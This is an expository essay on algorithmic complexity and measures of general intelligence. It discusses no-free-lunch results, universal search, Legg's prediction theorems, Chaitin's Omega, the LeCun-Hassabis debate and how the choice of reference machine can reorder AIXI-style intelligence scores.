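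Their second result is much stronger. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with the outputs it has seen. Suppose that there are N inputs, that the learner sees the outputs for a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of them, and that the function has a complexity of K bits. If the inputs themselves are simple to describe and N is large, the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most about

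2K / (N × θ).

For a function with a complexity of 100 bits, a million inputs and a θ of 1%, the limit is 200/10,000, or 2%. The full formula also has constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500, which could raise the limit to about 10%. Both figures are far below the 50% that the no-free-lunch theorem would predict. For a random function, K is about as large as N, so the formula gives a limit above 100%, which has no effect.

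The learner has to see a fair sample of the outputs. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the 16 inputs from 0000 to 1111, where the output is the first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight inputs, all the outputs are 0. The simplest guess is then that the output is always 0, which is wrong for all of the other eight. If coin tosses determine which inputs it sees, the learner will very probably find the right rule. The larger drawback is that no computer can run this learner, because it has to find the shortest description of a function.

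Simplicity helps much less in search. Everitt and colleagues prove that search methods can do better than random when simple functions count more, but that the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is because of functions that are 0 everywhere except at a single input. They are easy to describe, but a solver that has tried a thousand inputs and found only zeros cannot tell which of the remaining inputs is the exception. If all positions are equally likely, every method needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average to find it among N inputs.

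A large haystack is a problem even if such functions are rare. Suppose it takes ten bits to say that a function has a single needle, plus the bits for the needle's position. All the needle functions together then have about 1/1,024 of the total weight, however many inputs there are. With about a million inputs (2^20), they alone add 512 tries to the average. With 2^40 inputs, they add some 537 million. No method can stop the average from growing with the number of inputs, but a good method can still be much faster than a bad one, because the proportion of inputs that has to be tried may be tiny and may differ between methods.

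Every computable search method also has a worst case that is fairly simple. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and pick one on which it does as badly as possible. A 100-bit method therefore fails on some function whose description is little more than 100 bits plus the length of the simulating program. Everitt and colleagues give this little importance because such a function has a weight of only about 2^-100 and hardly affects the average. It still limits any hope of a perfect score, since the test will include a small system's worst case once n is large enough. A 300-bit test needn't include a worst case for a system whose shortest description takes millions of bits.

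These results apply to solvers that can't see how the function works. In an n-bit test made of checker problems, the solver can read the checker. If the checker compares the answer with a particular 40-digit number, the solver can copy the number without searching. A checker can also specify its answer indirectly, for example as a divisor of a large number. The solver then has all the information it needs but may lack the time to work out the answer.

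### LeCun, Hassabis and the optic nerve

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether humans are generally intelligent. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human generality is an illusion. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

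LeCun supports his view by counting functions. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits from one eye, and recognising a pattern means computing a yes/no function of those bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. LeCun estimates that a human brain could represent no more than 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them, based on 100 trillion connections between neurons at 32 bits each. This is a tiny fraction of the total. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said people don't notice this limit because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He compared this to measuring the pressure and temperature of a gas, which reveals almost nothing about the movements of its molecules, so that we experience them only as heat. In a February 2026 speech covered by Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial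 general intelligence*, LeCun repeated that humans are "extremely specialised".

The count is correct, but by that standard any physical system would be specialised. A system that could represent every one of these functions would need at least 2^1,000,000 bits of memory, a number with 301,030 digits. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits. So the count can't show that humans are more specialised than some other possible mind.

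LeCun's argument also counts the wrong functions for an n-bit test. It counts functions whose inputs are a million bits long, and almost all of these need about 2^1,000,000 bits to describe. At most 2^300 functions can be described in 300 bits, which is far below LeCun's upper limit on the number of functions a brain can compute. The brain's wiring may still prevent it from computing many of them, but memory for storing their descriptions isn't the obstacle.

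LeCun has a better argument in the same interview. Imagine that a surgeon cuts a newborn's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a fixed random order. The brain still receives all the information, but LeCun expects that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. A learner with no built-in assumption about neighbours would do equally well before and after the operation. Although this is a thought experiment, it points to a real kind of specialisation that doesn't depend on astronomically complex functions. Describing a random order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, but a short program could produce an order that is just as scrambled for all practical purposes, so an n-bit test could include such problems.

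Hassabis accepts, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a general system is one whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and both human brains and large AI models come close to this. LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess compared with computers. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

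Hassabis bases his claim on Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given unlimited time and memory. This ability is a poor guide to how a system would score on a test. A person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years, while a computer can do them in about a second. A new laptop with only a programming language installed has the same ability, apart from its limited memory, but it would solve none of the problems until someone wrote a program for it. To learn anything computable, a system has to find the right program as well as run it, and Turing-completeness doesn't imply that it will find that program in a reasonable time, or at all.

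*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, had already asked how people would do on randomly chosen programs. Its author thought that people would be hopeless at predicting complicated ones and would score very low on the scale that AIXI tops. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could make such predictions. Both may be right, since a low score can still be close to the highest possible within the time allowed. Only testing people would show how well they would score, since neither LeCun's count nor Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines gives any idea of this.

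### Is universal ability an infeasible goal?

LeCun and his colleagues argue his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing two meanings of "general" and maintain that humans can neither act intelligently in all computable environments nor adapt to every computable task. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answers Hassabis better than the count of functions does, because it concerns what a system can do with the resources it has.

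Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "not feasible". They cite a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no single method works best for every problem. They also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many tasks. They prefer AI systems that can quickly learn any useful task, and they propose measuring intelligence by the speed of learning. For example, they think the AI that predicts how proteins fold shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry.

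The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. The theorem concerns a uniform average over all functions, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and some agents do better than others under their weighting. The argument about energy assumes that each task needs its own share. But a single short procedure solves all 256 problems of the toy language, and it would need no more energy per problem if there were a million of them. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. A system can also get a high Legg-Hutter score without attending to infinitely many environments, because a finite number of them have nearly all the weight.

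Part of the disagreement is about what a definition is for. Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI research, so a definition that no system can meet is of little use to them. Legg and Hutter's definition is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top. The objection about finite resources still matters for a system that is supposed to score well, because even a finite set of short programs can include some that take longer to run than any computer could manage.

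## What would it take to solve them all?

With unlimited time, a very short program can solve every problem that has a solution and comes with a way to check it. Predicting the output of a hidden program is harder, because a predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n bits needs about n bits of information that no general method can supply. In practice, time is limited, so a solver also needs knowledge that shortens its search.

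### Why a table of answers isn't enough

The simplest way to pass a fixed test is to memorise the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a huge table, without any apparent intelligence. Legg answers that it doesn't matter how a system works, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. The n-bit test allows a more direct answer, because for large n the table couldn't exist. A 20-bit test has about a million answers, which fit on any phone. A 300-bit test has about 2 × 10^90 answers, while the universe contains at most 10^90 bits, by an estimate that Hibbard cites. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could store the answers to at most one problem in 10^77.

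A table can still solve part of the test, because random strings often describe simple problems. Suppose the first eight bits of each program give the number of bits that follow, from 0 to 255. If all strings count equally, each program length makes up 1/256 of the test. A table of all programs with up to 40 further bits covers 41 lengths, or 16% of the test, and has 2.2 trillion entries. Each further doubling of the table adds only 0.4 percentage points, so a score of 50% requires about 3 × 10^38 entries.

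A strength of the definition is that it can distinguish a system that computes answers from one that only recalls them. A system may do well on an ordinary benchmark of a few thousand questions because the answers were in its training data. In an n-bit test, the examiner can work out the highest score a system could get by storing answers in a given amount of memory. A system with that much memory that scores higher must be computing some of its answers.

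### Universal search

Computing the answers takes surprisingly little machinery if the solver can check them. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that every search problem of this kind has an algorithm that is at most a constant factor slower than the best possible one, apart from a small extra term. His method, universal search, looks for a program that produces the answer:

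1. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length L a share 2^-L of the time.
2. Whenever a program prints something, it runs the checker on the output.
3. It stops as soon as the checker accepts an output.

Most programs print nonsense or run forever, but the checker rejects the nonsense, and a program that never stops uses only its own share of the time. If some program of length L produces a solution in T steps, including checking, universal search needs at most about 2^L × T steps to find a solution, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is.

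For example, suppose the shortest adequate program has 50 bits and takes 1,000 steps. Universal search gives it one step in every 2^50, so the search finishes within about 1.1 × 10^18 steps. This would take 36 years at a billion steps per second, or about one second on a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second. If the program had 60 bits, the supercomputer would need 19 minutes. With 100 bits, it would need 40 million years.

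No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so a practical version works in phases. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes one in which phase i runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits. The 50-bit program first gets enough time in phase 60, when it can run for 1,024 steps. All the earlier phases together take no longer than phase 60, so restarting the programs in each phase at most doubles the work.

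The logarithm of 2^L × T is L + log₂ T. The lowest value of this sum for any program that produces the answer is the answer's Levin complexity, or Kt. In the example, Kt is about 50 + 10 = 60 bits. Adding one bit to a program therefore costs as much as doubling its running time. (Hernández-Orallo uses a version of Kt to set the difficulty of test items.)

Universal search may not find a clever method, even if one exists. Suppose a puzzle asks for a 30-digit divisor of a large number, and three programs can produce it. The lengths and times here are illustrative.

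| Program | Length (bits) | log₂ of running time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the divisor and prints it | 110 | 7 | 117 |
| Tries all numbers of up to 30 digits | 40 | 107 | 147 |
| Uses a clever method of factoring | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

Universal search would guess the divisor after about 2^117 steps, long before it reached the clever method, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. The method is worth finding only for a solver that can reuse it on later puzzles, and universal search keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next.

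### Can a better search avoid the cost?

The factor 2^L is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the size of the puzzle. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether this factor has to be exponential in L or could be polynomial, such as L² or L³. A polynomial is unlikely. If a puzzle has an m-bit answer, a program slightly longer than m bits can print it. A search that ran in time polynomial in L would therefore solve every puzzle with short, quickly checkable answers in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

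Hutter replaces the factor 2^L with a factor of 5, and his algorithm also works for problems such as multiplying matrices, where checking answers takes too long for universal search. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. But finding the proof takes a fixed number of steps, which at least doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's formula allows for more than 10^300 steps.

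So a short program can be fully general, but it needs an enormous amount of time. Universal search is one such program, and it solves every checker problem that has a solution, whatever n is. An n-bit test of such problems without a time limit would rank this trivial program at the top. Legg accepts that even an "absurdly inefficient" system counts as intelligent if it succeeds, but most people would hesitate to call a program intelligent if it only tries everything.

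With a time limit, universal search becomes a useful baseline. If it has about 10^18 steps for each problem, it can solve those with a Kt of up to about 60 bits. A computer a thousand times as fast adds only ten bits. A system that regularly solves harder problems within the same limit has an advantage over blind search.

### Prediction without a checker

In a generator problem, the solver must predict the next term before seeing it, and many programs fit the terms so far. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, examines what a solver would need to do this. The hidden program prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor is a program that takes any finite beginning of a sequence and always stops with a guess for the next bit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg puts no limit on its time, memory or the number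 of bits it sees before that point.

Even so, no predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor, one can write a contrary program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each guess. For example, if a predictor guesses whichever bit has come up more often, and 0 in a tie, the contrary sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The predictor gets every bit of this simple pattern wrong. Predicting probabilities instead doesn't help, because the contrary program can print the less likely bit each time.

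The contrary program consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, which takes some fixed number of bits, c. Legg's theorem follows from this:

*If a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n, then K(p) > n − c.*

The proof has three steps:

1. The contrary sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, because a program of that length prints it.
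2. The predictor fails to learn this sequence, although it learns all those with a complexity of at most n. The contrary sequence must therefore have a complexity greater than n.
3. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

A predictor that learns them all doesn't have to be much longer than this minimum. Legg's predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. To guess the next bit after seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then looks for a program whose first k output bits match the sequence so far, and copies that program's next output bit. Without h, the predictor couldn't determine when to stop waiting for programs that will never print another bit.

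For n = 300, storing h takes about 320 bits, so about 40 bytes of the right information and a short program would be enough to eventually learn every sequence in a 300-bit test. Large AI systems have far more memory than that, so the theorem doesn't rule them out because of their size. The difficulty is finding the right bits. No program can calculate h for every n, because it would provide a predictor much shorter than n bits, which the theorem rules out.

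Legg also proves that we can't identify the most powerful predictors mathematically. In any consistent formal system that can express such statements, there is a level of n beyond which no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000, a short program could go through all proofs in order until it found one, and then print the predictor. This program would need only the rules of the formal system and about 20 bits for n, so the predictor's complexity would be far below a million bits. But by the first theorem, it must be about a million. Legg estimates the limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

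Both theorems depend on sequences that no examiner could use. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. Only sequences whose programs repeatedly exceed the 2^n limit can require a complicated predictor. If the examiner stops every program after a fixed number of steps, as Ozelim and Zenil do, the test contains no such sequences.

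Time is still an obstacle, since the short predictor may need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make a single guess after seeing 100 bits. In his thesis, Legg suggests restricting both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and considering how quickly a predictor learns.

### Chaitin's halting probability

Legg's stored number h encodes the answers to an enormous number of questions in a few bits. Gregory Chaitin describes a simpler case in *From Philosophy to Program Size*. Someone has N programs and wants to know which will eventually halt. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question in every case. But if the person knows how many of the N programs halt, they can run all of them in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. The count takes only about log₂ N bits, so 300 bits are enough to reconstruct a table of 2^300 answers, given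 unlimited time.

Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, extends this trick to all programs. It is the probability that a program written by tossing coins will halt:

Ω = Σ 2^-|p|, summed over every program p that halts, where |p| is its length in bits.

The first n bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* gives the procedure. Stage K runs all programs of up to K bits for K seconds and adds 2^-|p| to a total for each program p that halts. The total rises towards Ω as K grows. If Ω begins with 0.1011 in binary, it lies between 11/16 and 12/16. Once the total has reached 11/16, no other program of up to four bits can halt, because it would add at least 1/16 and push the total above Ω.

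According to *The Halting Probability Omega*, calculating n bits of Ω takes an n-bit program, and proving what those bits are takes an n-bit theory. *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* states the limit on proof more exactly, saying that a theory with H bits of axioms can determine at most H + c bits of Ω, where c is a constant.

Asking whether an n-bit program halts is a problem of about n bits. To answer all such questions correctly, a solver would need n bits of information that it couldn't derive from a much shorter program or set of axioms. Chaitin points out that relatively few bits of Ω, which encodes this information, would in principle be enough to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is false. But even a solver given those bits would take far too long to use them, because the running total of the halting programs' probabilities approaches Ω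 extremely slowly.

### How learning saves time

People and AI models usually bring experience to a new problem. Ray Solomonoff observed in the 1980s that experience can speed up universal search. If a piece of code has often been useful, the solver can give it a short name, which makes every program that uses it shorter. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply this idea to reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer.

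Here the search goes through chains of thought instead of programs. Achille and Soatto define the cost of finding a solution, which they call "proper time", as

τ = T / P,

where T is the length of a successful chain and P is the probability that the model will produce it. If several chains succeed, τ is the lowest such ratio. For a chain of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with a probability of one in a million, τ is a billion. The formula matches the one for universal search, with 1/P in place of 2^L.

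Lucky guesses don't reduce τ. Suppose a solver has to find an n-bit password. It can guess the first k bits and then try all combinations of the rest, which takes only 2^(n−k) attempts. But the guess is right with probability 2^(−k), so τ is still 2^n.

Sampling one complete chain after another can take much longer than τ, because a single chain may go on forever. A better method, Levin tree search, keeps many unfinished chains and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. It finds a solution after visiting at most about 2τ points in the tree of possible chains. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) adapts this method to language models that may generate only a limited number of "thoughts", or intermediate steps.

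Training speeds up the search by making successful chains more likely. If it makes the right chain 2^b times as likely, the search becomes 2^b times as fast. Achille and Soatto identify b with the amount of information the training data contain about the solution. In the earlier example, training that reduced L from 50 bits to 20 would shorten the search from 36 years to about one second.

A solver also needs less knowledge when it has more time. If a problem takes 2^60 steps to solve without any knowledge, a solver limited to 2^20 steps needs at least 40 bits of relevant information, while one allowed 2^60 steps needs none. Achille and Soatto therefore warn that very large models might become "savants", which find correct answers by brute force without learning anything they could use elsewhere. Their argument is theoretical and applies when training rewards correct answers without penalizing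 time. To avoid the problem, they would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation.

They prove that the speed-up from past problems, measured in bits, can't exceed the complexity of the process that produces the problems. This is awkward for the n-bit test, because drawing random programs is a very simple process. A solver that already knows the reference machine's language would therefore gain almost nothing from further practice. Human writing seems to draw on an endless supply of facts and methods, so a solver can keep improving by learning from it.

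The proof leaves out the time needed to extract information from past problems, though. A solver with limited time could still benefit from remembering the results of long computations, such as what the most common short programs print.

The theory covers only problems with a checker, and τ can be hard to measure. If only one chain in a billion contains the decisive idea, an examiner may need billions of samples to estimate τ. Pass (2026) makes this objection in *The Value of a Prompt* and instead uses the median over many samples of a model's thinking, so rare lucky samples have no effect. His measure is practical to estimate, but it describes a model's typical performance rather than the fastest way to use it.

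### Generality with limited time and knowledge

When both time and memory are limited, what a solver stores matters as much as how much it stores. A solver with 1,000 bits of memory could keep either ten 100-bit answers or the 1,000-bit factoring method from the table above. Each answer saves the whole search for only one problem, while the method works for every puzzle of the same kind but takes a million steps each time. In a large random sample of n-bit problems, most of the harder ones will be new to the solver, so stored answers are of little use. A system is general, in this sense, if its knowledge shortens the search enough to solve a large share of the problems within the time limit.

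*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, a post on LessWrong, argues that no predictor with a given time limit can be the best on every problem, because for any such predictor, another in the same class does better on some sequence, by a factor that grows without bound. The post leaves open whether a predictor with more time could match every predictor with less.

An examiner can at least avoid setting problems that are certain to defeat a particular solver, by allowing the hidden programs less time per bit than the solver uses for each guess. A program that prints the opposite of each of the solver's guesses has to run the solver first, so it takes slightly longer than the solver and exceeds this limit.

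## Does the choice of description language decide who wins?

The choice of description language largely decides who wins. The problems in an n-bit test aren't hand-picked, but someone has to choose the reference machine that defines the language, and this choice determines which problems have short descriptions and therefore count most. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, either can come out ahead, depending on the language. The languages that give the strangest results are contrived, and rankings may be fairly stable among simple ones, but nobody has found a neutral language.

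### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem. A universal language can run programs written in any other language if it first receives an interpreter, which is a program that reads the other language's instructions and carries them out. If language A needs an interpreter of c bits to run programs in language B, then for every string x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

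where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. To prove this, one takes the shortest program for x in B and puts the interpreter in front of it. The interpreter is the same for every x, so c is a constant. If c is 1,000, it hardly matters for an object that takes a million bits to describe.

Real interpreters can be surprisingly short. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents short interpreters for two minimal languages. In lambda calculus everything is a function, and in combinatory logic every program consists of copies of two basic operations. The table also includes BF, a language with eight one-character instructions that Legg and Veness adapted for their test. The BF interpreter written in lambda calculus comes from *2012/tromp* (IOCCC, 2012), Tromp's entry in a contest for deliberately unreadable programs.

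| Interpreter for | Written in | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 124 |
| Lambda calculus | Lambda calculus | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 |
| BF | Lambda calculus | 893 |
| BF | BF | 1,269 |
| Turing machines (Roger Penrose's version) | Turing machine | 5,495 |

These lengths are large compared with the programs in a 300-bit test. Tromp's contest entry includes a 167-bit program in lambda calculus that prints which numbers are prime, so a 300-bit test in that language can include the primes. But the BF interpreter is three times as long as the longest program in the test, so the theorem can't guarantee that any particular BF problem appears there. Many simple ones will, because they also have short descriptions in lambda calculus.

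If c is larger than n, two n-bit tests may have no problems in common. Suppose the problems are 1,000-bit sequences and one language generates them from 100-bit programs. A second language runs the same programs but then flips the output at a fixed set of positions, which its designer chose with 1,000 coin tosses. If a sequence appeared in both tests, the flipped positions would be exactly those where two of the first language's outputs differ. At most 2^200 sets of positions meet that condition, out of the 2^1,000 that the coin tosses could have produced, so the chance that the tests share even one sequence is at most 2^-800, and each language's problems would look like noise to a solver used to the other.

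A larger n makes the sets of problems overlap more. A 300-bit test in lambda calculus is certain to include the problems that combinatory logic can describe in up to about 176 bits, and a 10,000-bit test is certain to include those it can describe in up to about 9,876 bits. But this doesn't make the scores agree, because a program's share of a test on random strings doesn't depend on n. The theorem allows a problem's share to shrink by a factor of up to 2^124, or about 2 × 10^37, when the language changes from combinatory logic to lambda calculus, so it allows almost any change in the scores.

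The theorem is more helpful for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that a predictor favouring short programs makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and that the choice of language changes this number only by a constant. A few hundred extra errors hardly matter in a million predictions, but they could make every answer wrong in a 100-term puzzle. Limiting the number of errors doesn't protect an agent that acts, because a single early mistake may be permanent.

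### A test that comes down to one environment

Legg and Hutter warned in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that the choice of reference machine could significantly affect the rankings of agents less complex than the machine. Hibbard then showed how large the effect can be. He picks any environment and builds a machine that runs it whenever a string begins with ten or fewer zeros followed by a 1. If the string begins with 11 zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal because it can run everything that an ordinary universal machine can. But an examiner who draws random strings will get the chosen environment in 2,047 out of 2,048 cases.

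The Legg-Hutter formula counts only the shortest program for each environment, but the result is similar. The chosen environment has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2, while all the others together have a weight of less than 0.001. Hibbard concludes that the measure needs some constraint on the reference machine, and he repeats the point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

A single environment is a poor test of intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives a short proof for agents and environments without randomness. An agent that replays a clever agent's recorded actions from an environment, ignoring everything it observes, earns exactly the same reward in that environment as the clever agent.

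Leike and Hutter use a similar construction against AIXI. They scale the score so that an agent with the maximum reward at every step would get 1. Suppose that AIXI, using an ordinary language, starts by pressing left. Leike and Hutter take a heaven-or-hell environment like Hutter's, in which pressing left leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. They then alter the examiner's language so that this environment has 99.9% of the weight. All the environments of the original language share the remaining 0.1% in their old proportions. The new scores are:

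- AIXI: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (its original score), which is at most 0.001.
- An agent that always presses right: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (its original score), which is at least 0.999.

If AIXI originally scored 0.9 and the agent that always presses right, which never learns anything, scored 0.1, then AIXI now scores 0.0009 and the other agent scores 0.9991.

The altered language is very close to the original, since it can run any of the old programs with only ten extra bits. These could be ten zeros in front, which a random string has about once in 1,000 draws. A 310-bit test in the new language therefore contains every problem from the 300-bit test in the old one, but the problems come up with different frequencies.

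Counting each distinct problem once would remove this bias, but the choice of language could still skew the results. An examiner could design a language in which most strings describe environments that all penalize pressing left and differ only in what they display.

### Languages that mislead the agent

AIXI also has its own description language, and it is guaranteed the top score only if the examiner uses the same one. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if the examiner's language is ordinary and AIXI's is unusual.

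A "dogmatic prior" is a set of starting weights built around a chosen policy, which can be any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, all rewards stop forever. This environment might have, for example, 1,000 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together.

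An obedient agent can't discover that the threat is empty, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones look the same until the agent disobeys. The ratio therefore stays at 1,000 to 1. Suppose AIXI expects obedience to bring 1% of the maximum reward. Disobedience has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of bringing the full reward, so its expected reward is at most about 0.1% of the maximum, and AIXI obeys. It will disobey only if it expects less than that from obedience.

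Suitable weights make AIXI imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes. If the policy gets only every third bit right in a prediction task, AIXI does too, although coin tosses would get half of them right. If the policy has nearly the lowest possible score in the examiner's language, so does AIXI.

This also means that any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score in some language. If the examiner adopts the language with the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI gets the highest score by definition, and the policy comes close because it behaves almost exactly like AIXI. The threat works only on agents that plan ahead. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward.

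Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" gives all agents the same score when only a fixed number of actions count. Suppose 100 actions count, and each is a press of left or right. Every program in the language must begin with a 100-bit key, with one bit for each action, and a 1 swaps left and right at that step. The rest is an ordinary program, which receives the agent's actions after any swaps. All keys are equally common, so whatever the agent does, the ordinary program receives every sequence of 100 actions equally often. In a 300-bit test, each string would consist of a 100-bit key and a 200-bit program, and the best learner would tie with an agent that acts at random. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because it has no programs shorter than the key, and because the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

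Hutter's minimum requirement for an optimal agent is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this requirement, so it doesn't help to choose between agents either. If two agents act alike up to some point and then choose differently, one environment leads them to that point and then rewards only the first agent, while another rewards only the second. An examiner can put either agent ahead by using a machine like Hibbard's to give nearly all the weight to the environment that rewards that agent.

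Checker problems are less vulnerable to the choice of language, because the solver can read what counts as a correct answer and doesn't have to risk everything on an uninformed first move. A system that solves every solvable problem gets the highest possible score in any language, but one that solves only some can still benefit from a language in which the problems it solves come up more often.

### The search for a natural language

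Hibbard tries to exclude contrived languages with a general rule that programs be written in an ordinary programming language and have a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum should prevent a few tiny programs from dominating the score. Hibbard also wants the language to include arithmetic, because short programs that combine arithmetic with "if" statements usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world often does.

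Requiring a minimum length isn't enough, since nearly all strings of every length run the same environment on his earlier machine. The main protection is using an ordinary programming language, and whether a language is ordinary is a matter of judgement rather than a mathematical condition.

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example its number of states and symbols. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the reference machine and some trusted one, but someone must then choose the trusted machine. The limit on interpreter length would also have to be extremely strict, because even if the reference machine could run the trusted machine's programs with only three extra bits, up to 7/8 of the weight could go to a single environment.

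Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to work out which computers are natural using only the computers' own properties. His example of an unnatural computer has a string of a million coin tosses built in. If a program begins with 0, the computer prints this string. If it begins with 1, the computer passes the remaining bits to an ordinary computer. The string therefore has a probability of more than 1/2 on this computer, compared with about 2^-1,000,000 on the ordinary one. The standard theory treats both computers as equally good.

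Müller noticed that the unnatural computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, whereas the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one. He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer, so that it keeps turning into other universal computers. If the process spent a stable proportion of its time on each computer in the long run, these proportions could serve as natural weights. Unnatural computers would have low weights because others rarely turn into them.

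The proportions do not exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers, each of which turns into a slightly modified copy of itself with a probability that rises along the chain: 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so once the process enters the chain, it has at least that chance of never coming back.

Some restricted sets of computers have stable proportions, but no such set is uniquely natural. If every computer in a set renames its outputs by the same reversible rule, the result is another set that is equally natural. For example, a description of a gas could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on language will run into this ambiguity. The language that flips bits according to coin tosses is also a renaming of this kind, though a much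 more contrived one.

Others have proposed comparing agents without a weighted sum or description lengths. Alexander treats environments as voters in an election, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it. This gives a consistent ranking, but someone has to choose which environments vote and which groups of them can decide the election, and a different choice can reverse the result.

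In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) blames the problem on the interpreter between AIXI and the world. He instead describes the agent as part of the world, and replaces short descriptions with "weak" rules, which apply to as many tasks as possible. Even if this works as a theory of learning, an examiner who writes problems as strings of bits still needs a language to interpret them.

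Some guarantees also hold in any language, but only in the long run. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective" but proves that Thompson sampling eventually performs as well as the best policy. An agent using this method picks a possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then repeats the process. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the agent will do in a test of fixed length. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can meet this kind of standard by walking into a trap, because once the agent has nothing left to gain, every action is optimal.

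### Choosing a language and admitting the choice

In practice, nobody has to use a contrived language. Legg and Veness accepted that bad reference machines exist but expected a simple, natural one to give sensible results. In their test, small changes to the machine barely affected the ranking of agents, though they call this only one data point. Legg and Hutter likewise found the order of their simple example agents "not particularly sensitive" to natural choices of machine.

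Deliberate rigging also requires knowing about the candidates. To punish AIXI's first action, an examiner has to know what that action is. Choosing the language before anyone knows which systems will take the test can therefore prevent much of the problem.

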